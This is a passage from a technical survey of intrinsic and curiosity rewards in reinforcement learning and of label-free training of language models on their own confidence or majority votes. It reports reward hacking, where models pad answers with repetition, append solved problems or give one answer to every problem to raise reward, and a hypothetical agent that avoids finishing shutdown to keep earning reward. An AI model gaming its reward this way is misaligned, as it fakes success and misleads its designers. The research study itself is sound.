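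The test used a car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. Each figure is the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that an agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without the noise control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among several prediction models | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
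| Prediction error | 91% | 13% |

Learning progress lost the least to the noise, but two older bonuses explored more when there was none.

A progress bonus still rewards an agent for learning things irrelevant to its task. If the television showed a long film instead of static, a forager could keep earning the bonus by learning to predict each scene, though this would never help it find food. The reward that Zheng and colleagues learned for Empty Rooms avoided this problem, but only after training on many earlier lifetimes of the same task.

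### Behaviour on tasks that agents can learn anyway

Most tests of curiosity use tasks that an agent cannot learn without a bonus, so there is no ordinary behaviour to compare with. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses mostly grid worlds that an agent can learn from the objective alone. Its design is adapted from *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025), which found that bonuses based on visit counts led to the best exploration when the agent received a simple grid, but worked much less well when it received images.

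The agents earned a reward only for completing the task, and a larger one for completing it quickly. They trained with no bonus, a visit-count bonus, a prediction-error bonus, or an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random. The researchers tuned each bonus's weight by hand for each map, from 1 down to 0.000001, and ran each combination ten times. Their paper gives three different training lengths, but the listed settings come to about 2 million frames.

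They then let each trained agent act for 5,000 steps and compared the squares it visited with those visited by an agent trained without a bonus:

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{5000} \sum_{\text{squares}} \big| \text{visits with bonus} - \text{visits without} \big|$$

A divergence of 0 means identical visits, and 2 means no squares in common. Half the divergence is the share of time spent in different places.

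| Bonus | Fetch a key, open a door | Empty room | Four rooms | Open red door, then blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

All three bonuses changed behaviour on every map, and the entropy bonus usually changed it most. Agents trained with versions of these bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged also diverged from the agent trained without a bonus, by 0.32 to 0.79. Some of this divergence may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the study does not report how much two agents trained without a bonus differ from each other.

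Some of the changes helped. On the key map and the two-door map, agents without a bonus failed to learn in two runs out of ten, while those with a count or prediction-error bonus learned every time. In the empty room, the agents with bonuses took more direct routes. On a larger key map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, and those with the ordinary version did so in four runs out of ten.

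In the four rooms, however, all three bonuses lowered the average return. Agents with entropy or prediction-error bonuses lingered in the rooms near the start and seldom reached the goal early in training. On the two-door map, agents with the entropy bonus learned to go to the red door and then ignored the blue one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that these agents learned to avoid the blue door because opening it only sometimes led to success.

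### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models trained on problems with checkable answers often settle early on a narrow range of solutions, and researchers have tried curiosity bonuses to keep them exploring. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists 14 earlier attempts to improve exploration, including bonuses based on entropy, counts and random network distillation.

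Counting is difficult because two long answers are almost never identical. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried grouping similar answers and counting each group, but most answers fell into the same few groups. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures novelty from the model's internal activations, which avoids training an extra network.

Dai and colleagues settled on a bonus $B$ for answers that the model itself finds improbable. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) to a question $q$,

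$$B = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for token $o_t$ given the question and the earlier tokens. A model could collect this bonus indefinitely by writing improbable nonsense, so they capped it at a fraction of the reward for correctness, which keeps a penalty for a wrong answer from turning into a reward. They also tried several ways of reducing the weight during training. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems, for a model with 4 billion parameters.

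| Weight on the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls steadily | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

Without decay, the bonus brought no gain on average. On the 2024 AIME competition, it lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 39.0%, while the schedule with an abrupt drop raised that share to 48.5%. The set has only 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem, and the order of the schedules is less certain than it appears in the table.

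A bonus may also add little when a model already varies its approach. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by looking up documents, with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The model gained less than one rewarded only for correct answers, but the comparison is not fair because a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps.

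### Small weights and decay

The case for curiosity bonuses is that agents fail some tasks without them. Without a bonus, no agent found the goal in the nine-room maze or learned the larger key map. On Private Eye, an Atari detective game, random network distillation raised the average score from 105 to 8,666. An agent that is sometimes distracted is more useful than one that never learns the task, and the designer can keep the bonus's weight small or reduce it later.

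The agent stays on task only if the bonus's weight is below a threshold that depends on the task. For the forager with a meal every 20 steps, the threshold is $0.05/b$. If a meal took 2,000 steps, it would be $0.0005/b$, a hundred times lower. Tasks with rare rewards are therefore both the ones that most need a bonus and the ones that a lasting bonus most easily overrides. Before training, the designer usually doesn't know how often a good agent would succeed or how large a bonus it could find somewhere in the environment. Even at the smallest positive weight, the bonus determines what the agent does when several behaviors score equally on the objective. This matters if the designer cares about something that the objective leaves out, such as keeping a robot away from hazards.

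Decay removes the bonus from the reward, but the agent keeps the habits and estimates it formed earlier. Suppose the forager's bonus weight starts at 1 and halves every 100,000 steps, and $b$ is 0.5. Watching static remains the best policy for about 330,000 steps, so if training ends before then, the forager never returns to its food. If training continues, the forager still has to discover that meals are now worth more than static, which it may never do if it has almost stopped trying other actions.

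A bonus can also decay too early. In the billion-frame runs, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw some scores fall late in training, which they attribute to bonuses that had collapsed and left the agents exploring too little. Bonuses that fade by themselves can also be mistimed. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect an agent with a count bonus to end up with the same policy as one without, given enough training, but after the training they could run, the two still differed on every map.

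## Language models rewarded by their own confidence

Dai and colleagues gave a language model a bonus for answers to which it assigned a low probability. Reversing the sign of their formula rewards high-probability answers instead. Several research groups have trained models on such rewards without an answer key. The designer wants correct answers, but the reward is based on the model's own confidence. Accuracy often rises at first about as fast as it would with an answer key, but it usually falls again in long runs on large sets of problems.

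Reinforcement learning for mathematics or programming usually relies on a checker, which compares the model's answer with a stored solution or runs its program against tests. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this restricts training to problems for which someone can supply an answer or a test. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adds that experts have to prepare the solutions and tests, and that people may eventually be unable to evaluate the work of more capable models.

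### Certainty and agreement

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort these rewards into two families. *Certainty* rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Zhao and colleagues' version is called self-certainty. For an answer of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, it is

$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid o_{<t}, q)\big)$$

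where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model finds all next tokens equally likely, and it grows as the model's probabilities become more uneven. Other certainty rewards use low entropy, the average log-probability of the tokens, or the product of their probabilities.

*Agreement* rewards compare several answers to the same question. The model makes $N$ attempts $o_1, \dots, o_N$, and the most frequent final answer takes the place of the answer key:

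$$r_{\text{agreement}}(o_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o_i \text{ ends in the most frequent answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both families assume that a model is more often right when it is confident or consistent.

### Early gains without an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions without the answers, using majority vote to determine the reward. On the 2024 AIME competition, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

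The trained model also did better than the vote that had started its training. He and colleagues report that a vote among 1,024 attempts by the untrained 7B model was right 50.8% of the time, while single attempts by the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They give the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches Zuo and colleagues' result for AMC, an easier competition.)

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics and programming. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

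| Reward in training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for self-certainty worked nearly as well on mathematics as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and better on code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the self-certainty reward encourages the model to write out more of its reasoning, which also helps with programming.

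Majority voting worked on AIME even though the first votes were right on only 37% of the problems. A wrong vote can still give most attempts the correct reward. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and eight attempts produce 12 twice and six other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12. The six other attempts earn 0, as they would have with an answer key, so six of the eight rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and found that 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

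That figure makes the method look better than it is, because whenever the vote is wrong, every attempt that earns a reward is wrong too. In these cases, fewer of the rewards are correct as the model becomes more consistent. Once all eight attempts give the wrong answer 12, none of the rewards is correct.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues worked out how majority voting changes the answers to a single problem. Let $p$ be the majority answer's share, meaning the probability that an attempt ends in it. At each step, the model maximises its reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from its current policy. The optimal new policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$:

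$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta} \, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a starting share of 0.40, the odds start at 0.67 and grow by a factor of 2.72 at each step. The share rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Their theorem extends this to all of training under two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same from the first vote onward, and each update must cover at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimal policy. The share of the initial majority answer then approaches 1. If each step reached the optimum, each step would eventually multiply the share's distance from 1 by about $e^{-1/\beta}$.

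Each real update moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. In a check on four individual problems with 1,024 attempts per vote, one majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. None of the four majority answers changed. Ordinary runs used only eight attempts per vote, which makes the majority answer more likely to change.

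The penalty in the derivation measures distance from the current policy at each step, so it slows the process without stopping it. If it measured distance from the original policy throughout, the share in the example would stop at 0.64. He and colleagues used no penalty in their default runs, so $\beta$ describes an idealised update rather than a setting of the experiments. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This short delay is unsurprising, because the formula with $\beta = 0.005$ allows the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

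The proof covers majority voting. For most certainty rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument, and they acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate one.

If the theorem's assumptions held for every problem, the trained model would always give the answer that won the first vote, and its accuracy would settle at that vote's accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' models did better than that, and models that collapse do much worse. Both outcomes depend on effects the theorem doesn't cover. The majority answer can change during training, and training on one problem can change the answers to others.

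### Rise and fall

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the answer key. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking.

They looked for settings that would prevent this by testing five different rewards while varying the randomness of the model's attempts, the number of attempts, the batch size and the penalty. Even with the most stable combination, collapse still occurred at about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

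More attempts per vote made training less stable. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) helps explain why a larger vote doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A vote among nine attempts picks the wrong answer about 73% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time. More attempts reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a model that is usually wrong. Without outside supervision, a designer generally can't tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

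The five rewards failed in three ways:

- **Gradual decline.** Self-certainty and majority voting lost accuracy slowly and did not collapse within one pass.
- **Very short answers.** The product of token probabilities falls with every extra token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003.
- **Repetition.** The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise them by padding its answer with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

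He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Training on self-certainty stayed stable, though with little improvement, at every number of attempts they tried. In another experiment, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on worked examples, and more than 80% of its majority-vote rewards were correct throughout the run. These runs were short, however, and in both of their comparisons between models of different sizes, the larger one collapsed sooner.

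They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward, to see whether training corrects mistakes. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its initial answer, right or wrong, and became more confident.

### The same answer to every problem

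*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the rise and fall with a larger model. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps on the DAPO problems and then dropped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always produce a unanimous vote.

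The sharpening theorem predicts instead that the model will settle on each problem's own majority answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the difference to parameters that all problems share. An update that makes the answer 1 more likely on one problem can make it slightly more likely on every other, and these small effects add up over many problems. The paper reports that, in a small test network, removing the shared part of the update prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a similar analysis and proposes blocking updates on the text of the final answer, so that training changes only the reasoning before it.

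*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to wrong votes. In its experiments, the votes became steadily less accurate before performance collapsed, and leaving out the wrong ones, which requires an answer key, kept training stable. The two explanations are compatible, since a wrong vote can reinforce a bad answer and shared parameters can then spread it.

### Small sets of problems

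He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions each with 32 and 512 problems, only the runs with 512 collapsed, and all three did.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is because the training algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem, so it has nothing to learn from when they all agree. A small set of problems soon reaches this point, whereas a large one keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree.

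This makes majority voting better suited to test-time training, where a model adapts to a small set of questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, accuracy rose and stayed up on both those problems and AIME 2024.

Accuracy on both competitions also improved after training on 32 other problems for which almost all the initial votes were wrong. The model can't have learned correct answers from those votes. It may have learned something more general, such as how to format an answer. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues attributes early gains partly to formatting. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable cases, because the model had also corrected them when it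 trained on them directly.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) offers further evidence that training can do more than sharpen existing preferences. Its method uses the full text of the agreeing solutions to guide each token, instead of giving one reward per attempt. After training, the model solved problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, and its majority vote became more accurate. This does not prove that the ability was new, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 32 times in a row about 72% of the time.

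### The model collapse step

Some models train on majority-vote rewards for longer than others before collapsing, and He and colleagues use this difference to predict which ones will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the *model collapse step* as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards are correct. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models from three families reached it after 14 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from training with an answer key. Measuring the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

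This measure requires knowing the true answers, although He and colleagues describe it as needing no answer key. They define a reward as correct if it matches the one that the true answer would give. A designer without the true answers would need another sign of collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found two such signs. The model's reward and its distance from the original model both rose suddenly just as accuracy began to fall.

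### Fixed labels and outside checks

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify using the answers to just 1% of the problems. They trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed collapse beyond three passes. They also used the original model's votes as fixed labels, which made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as votes that changed during training.

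Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with a fixed source of reward. When the original model scored self-certainty throughout training, the trained model learned by about the 100th update to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when the current model did the scoring. The two results can be reconciled because a fixed label rewards one final answer per problem, while a fixed scoring model assigns a reward to any text, including padding that its designers never considered.

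Other remedies make the vote more reliable. Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when its attempts disagree, and it matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares the model's answers across related versions of a question and uses a slowly changing copy of the model as a teacher. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards reduce bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

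With an outside checker, the reward no longer depends on the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time, the right answer 10% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. With $\beta = 1$ and three fully optimised steps, rewarding the majority answer raises the popular wrong answer to 93% and cuts the right one to about 1%. A checker that rewards only the right answer raises it from 10% to 69%. The update rule is the same in both cases, but the checker gives a wrong answer no reward, however often the model repeats it.

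Proof checkers and program execution can test a model's output without relying on the model's confidence. Finding a proof may take years, but a proof checker can verify it in seconds. The model still has to succeed occasionally to learn anything from these checks.

He and colleagues' own experiment with checking is less clear-cut, because the model judged its own work. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and a short program could have checked the arithmetic exactly. The model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as it began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. It did much better than a model trained on an entropy reward. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions.

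*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding evidence from tools to the vote, so a wrong answer can lose even if it is the most common. Even a fully independent check covers only what it tests, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. The NetHack program that accepted a hallucinated oracle was also an outside check.

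## What happens when the environment or the agent changes

Anyone who selects a reward tests it with one agent, in certain environments and for one purpose, and all three can change later. The forager may end up in a corridor where most boxes are empty. Its designer may give it a better planner, or may decide that it should leave the food alone. In the optimal reward problem, these are changes to the distribution of environments $P(E)$, the agent $A$ and the fitness function $F$, respectively. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides shifts more finely, separating, for example, a new starting position from obstacles that begin to move and from a field of view displaced by one square.

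### How far the guarantee reaches

Suppose that scores on the objective lie between 0 and 1, and that on average over $P(E)$ an agent trained on the selected reward scores 0.1 more than one trained on the objective itself. Let $d(E)$ be this lead in environment $E$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The agent now moves to environments drawn from another distribution, $Q(E)$. The *total variation distance* $\delta$ between the two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The most harmful move takes probability from an environment where the lead is 1 to one where it is −1, which costs 2 for each unit moved. So

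$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[d] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[d] - 2\delta \;=\; 0.1 - 2\delta$$

The selected reward is sure to stay ahead only if $\delta$ is below 0.05, and this limit can't be raised without further assumptions. Suppose the selected reward raises the score from 0 to 1 in a tenth of the environments and makes no difference elsewhere, so its lead is 0.1. Replacing half of that tenth with environments where the reward lowers the score from 1 to 0 reduces the lead to zero.

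This is a worst case, and most real changes will be less harmful. If the lead always lay between −0.1 and 0.3 in both old and new environments, the factor of 2 would shrink to 0.4 and the limit would rise to 0.25. But a designer who has tested the reward only on $P(E)$ doesn't know that range. If every new environment had zero probability under $P(E)$, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be −1.9, which is useless because no lead can fall below −1. The average over $P(E)$ therefore guarantees nothing about wholly new environments, and a designer has to know something about how such rewards fail.

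### Means treated as ends

Learned intrinsic rewards can fail when they reward a step towards the goal that the agent can repeat without ever reaching the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that in some environments even a small reward of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour.

They write $r$ for the reward that expresses what a person wants, and $V_*$ for the value of each state under the best policy for $r$. (Value here means how much more reward than average the agent can expect from that state onward.) A proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

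$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

Here $c$ is positive, $k$ is any constant, and $\beta \in (0, 1]$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy rewards the agent only for being in promising states.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ and takes the agent to the means state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal state, which has a large reward $M$ and sends the agent straight back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should keep cycling through the three states. One cycle takes $1/\varepsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$.

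Now let the proxy equal $r$ except at the means, where it is 1 instead of −1. The table uses $M = 20$. The paper's illustration has $\varepsilon = 1/15$, and the last column shows what happens when leaving the common state becomes harder.

| Average per step | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Going round, true reward | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Going round, proxy reward | 1.24 | 0.21 |
| Staying at the means, proxy reward | 1 | 1 |
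| True reward of the proxy's best policy | 1.12 | −1 |

At 1 in 15, the best policy under the proxy is also the best under the true reward, so a designer who tested the proxy there would find nothing wrong. At 1 in 100, the best policy under the proxy is to walk to the means and stay there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The best policy under the proxy changes at 1 in 19 because it takes longer to get back to the goal, even though the proxy and the goal stay the same.

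The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the general condition. If the common state pays nothing, the agent stays at the means when

$$\hat r(\text{means}) > \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\, \hat r(\text{goal})$$

With a goal worth 20, the threshold is 1.25 at 1 in 15 and about 0.2 at 1 in 100. Under the definition, a degree of conflation of about 0.13 is enough in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Theorem 1 extends this to any degree of conflation, however small, as long as it doesn't shrink towards zero. For some large enough $M$ and small enough $\varepsilon$, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1.

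Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to two properties of the environment. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Others have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them as often as it likes. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work.

Human judgements can give rise to a conflated reward. A person comparing two short clips of an agent tends to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The usual method of fitting a reward to these choices assumes that they depend only on the reward collected during the clip, so it treats the position's future promise as reward for being in that state. The fitted reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant if every clip is a single step, the comparisons link all the states, and data are unlimited. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon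 = 1/100$, that reward traps the agent for any $M$ above about 1.01.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that looks similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward fitted to human preferences climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which a person wants an agent to shut itself down. If the agent gets a small reward for each step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking such steps.

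None of these theorems covers rewards found by a search for faster learning, so the connection is an inference from how such searches work. A search keeps rewards that lead to high scores within a limited lifetime, and agents learn sooner when something before the goal earns a reward. In Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment, the best reward function rewarded agents for opening a box, which had no value under the objective. The search also discards rewards whose agents get stuck, but only if this happens in the environments it uses. The rewards it keeps may therefore give intermediate steps a value that is safe when the goal is close but unsafe when it is far away.

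People who write rewards by hand make the same mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a version of the grid in which an agent can't eat while thirsty. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When these were in adjacent corners, the best policy under 25 of the 30 rewards was the right one, but when they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 14. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. This was harmless when the food and water were close together, but when they were far apart, the best policy was to keep drinking and go hungry.

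Most participants (83%) assigned rewards by asking how good it was to be in each state, which is close to asking for the state's value. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which might lead an agent to prefer collecting a modest reward forever.

### A searched reward meets a new task and a new action

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested what a search for rewards buys outside the environments it used, and published the plan for the tests before running the search. The agent has four "needs", and a different event relieves each one: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. If $h_k$ is the current level of need $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, the intrinsic reward for a step is the fall in

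$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

The search set twelve numbers: each need's weight, how much an event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. An evolutionary search and a random one each tried 120 candidates on two tasks that involve fetching a key and opening a locked door. The new task had several rooms, with the key in a side room and more than one door to open. The figures are success rates averaged over all of training, in 20 runs.

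| Added to the objective's reward | Key and door (used in search) | Unlock and pick up (used in search) | Several rooms (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Best reward from random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Best reward from evolutionary search | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hand-designed reward for needs | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The evolved reward clearly transferred, since agents without it learned almost nothing on the new task. But it led to reliable success in only 4 of 20 runs, whereas the hand-designed reward did so in all 20. The comparison is uneven because the hand-designed reward for this task was given only for picking up the key and opening the locked door, so its designer had already specified which events matter. Metoyer suggests that the agent receives the evolved reward for the first door it opens, which on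 the new task may be the wrong one, but did not test this.

The results also show that a lead of 0.1 measured in a search may be partly luck, even before the environment or the agent changes. During the search, all three evolutionary finalists scored higher than all three random ones. When Metoyer retrained agents on the six finalists with fresh random seeds, the order reversed, and the top evolutionary candidate fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Selection from noisy scores would explain the fall but not why the random finalists improved. The new seeds may also have contributed.

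The second test added an action that sets every need to zero. An agent that takes it at the start of an episode immediately receives about 0.64 in intrinsic reward, the maximum for a whole episode. On the key-and-door task, the average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents trained on the objective alone.

An agent could have used the shortcut once and then fetched the key and opened the door, collecting nearly all of both rewards. But three of the needs never grow back, so after a reset, picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn the extra reward that had made the task learnable. Late in training, the agents used the shortcut on 8% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent acting at random, and the rest of their behaviour had also stayed close to random. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search, though this doesn't help with exploits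 the designer fails to foresee.

### New dynamics and unfamiliar objects

Learned rewards have done better when only how the environment works changes. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned in a simulated moon landing without wind could still be used to train a lander that performed well in wind. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward also still worked after the controls changed. In both cases the same outcomes remained good, and the new agent only had to find another way to reach them.

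Unfamiliar objects are harder to handle. According to *GIFT* (2026), a robot's reward learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to states that contain modelling clay, even if both objects serve the same purpose in the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives a more alarming example, in which a robot encounters lava for the first time and its reward happens to rate the lava as safe ground.

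A designer can reduce these risks by learning the reward from more varied conditions. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour under a single set of dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on an earlier result that a reward inferred from an expert's behaviour can transfer to new dynamics if the expert has acted under sufficiently different ones. Because demonstrations are hard to obtain, the method first cycles through the available dynamics and then collects demonstrations where they would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations, and its theoretical guarantee holds for transfer to any dynamics. The method assumes that the expert's goal stays the same throughout.

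### A stronger planner

A reward can also fail because the agent improves. The three-state example shows this when $M = 20$, $\varepsilon = 1/100$, and the agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. The figures are the true reward per step.

| How far the agent looks ahead | Planning with the true reward | Planning with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 0.19 |
| Two steps or more | 0.19 | −1 |

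With the true reward, an agent that looks one step ahead never leaves the common state, because it can foresee only the −1 at the means. The proxy gives 1 at the means, so the agent goes there. It then moves on, because moving on gives 20 and staying gives only 1. The proxy works very well for this agent, and any search over rewards would select it over the true reward.

The proxy helps an agent that looks one step ahead, but an agent that looks two steps ahead does better with the true reward. With the true reward, it takes into account the 20 that follows the −1 and goes round as intended. With the proxy, it reaches the means and finds that staying for one step and then moving on earns 21, while moving on at once earns 20. It therefore stays, makes the same calculation on the next step, and never reaches the goal.

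This example is constructed, and evidence from trained or planning agents is thin. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at every planning depth, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent starts planning deeper but keeps its old reward. Sorg's thesis does compare two fixed rewards over time in the grid with worms and fish, one that was best for a life of 25,000 steps and one that was best for 26,000. The agent with the first reward kept eating worms, while the agent with the second learned to fish, had caught up by step 26,000 and gained more per step from then on. A designer who kept the first reward for a longer life would therefore lose a little more with every step.

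### A different learner

Booth and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewards fit particular agents. They call a reward *overfitted* if it beats another reward with the learners used to choose it but loses to that reward across a wider range of learners. In their survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

They tested 5,196 rewards on the hunger-and-thirst grid, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each reward they trained ten Q-learning agents and counted the steps without hunger over 2,000 episodes. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

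| What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

How well a reward worked with one setting barely predicted how well it would work with another. A smaller test compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms on 107 rewards written by the 30 participants. The rankings of the rewards were again unrelated for most pairs of algorithms, and the highest correlation was 0.25.

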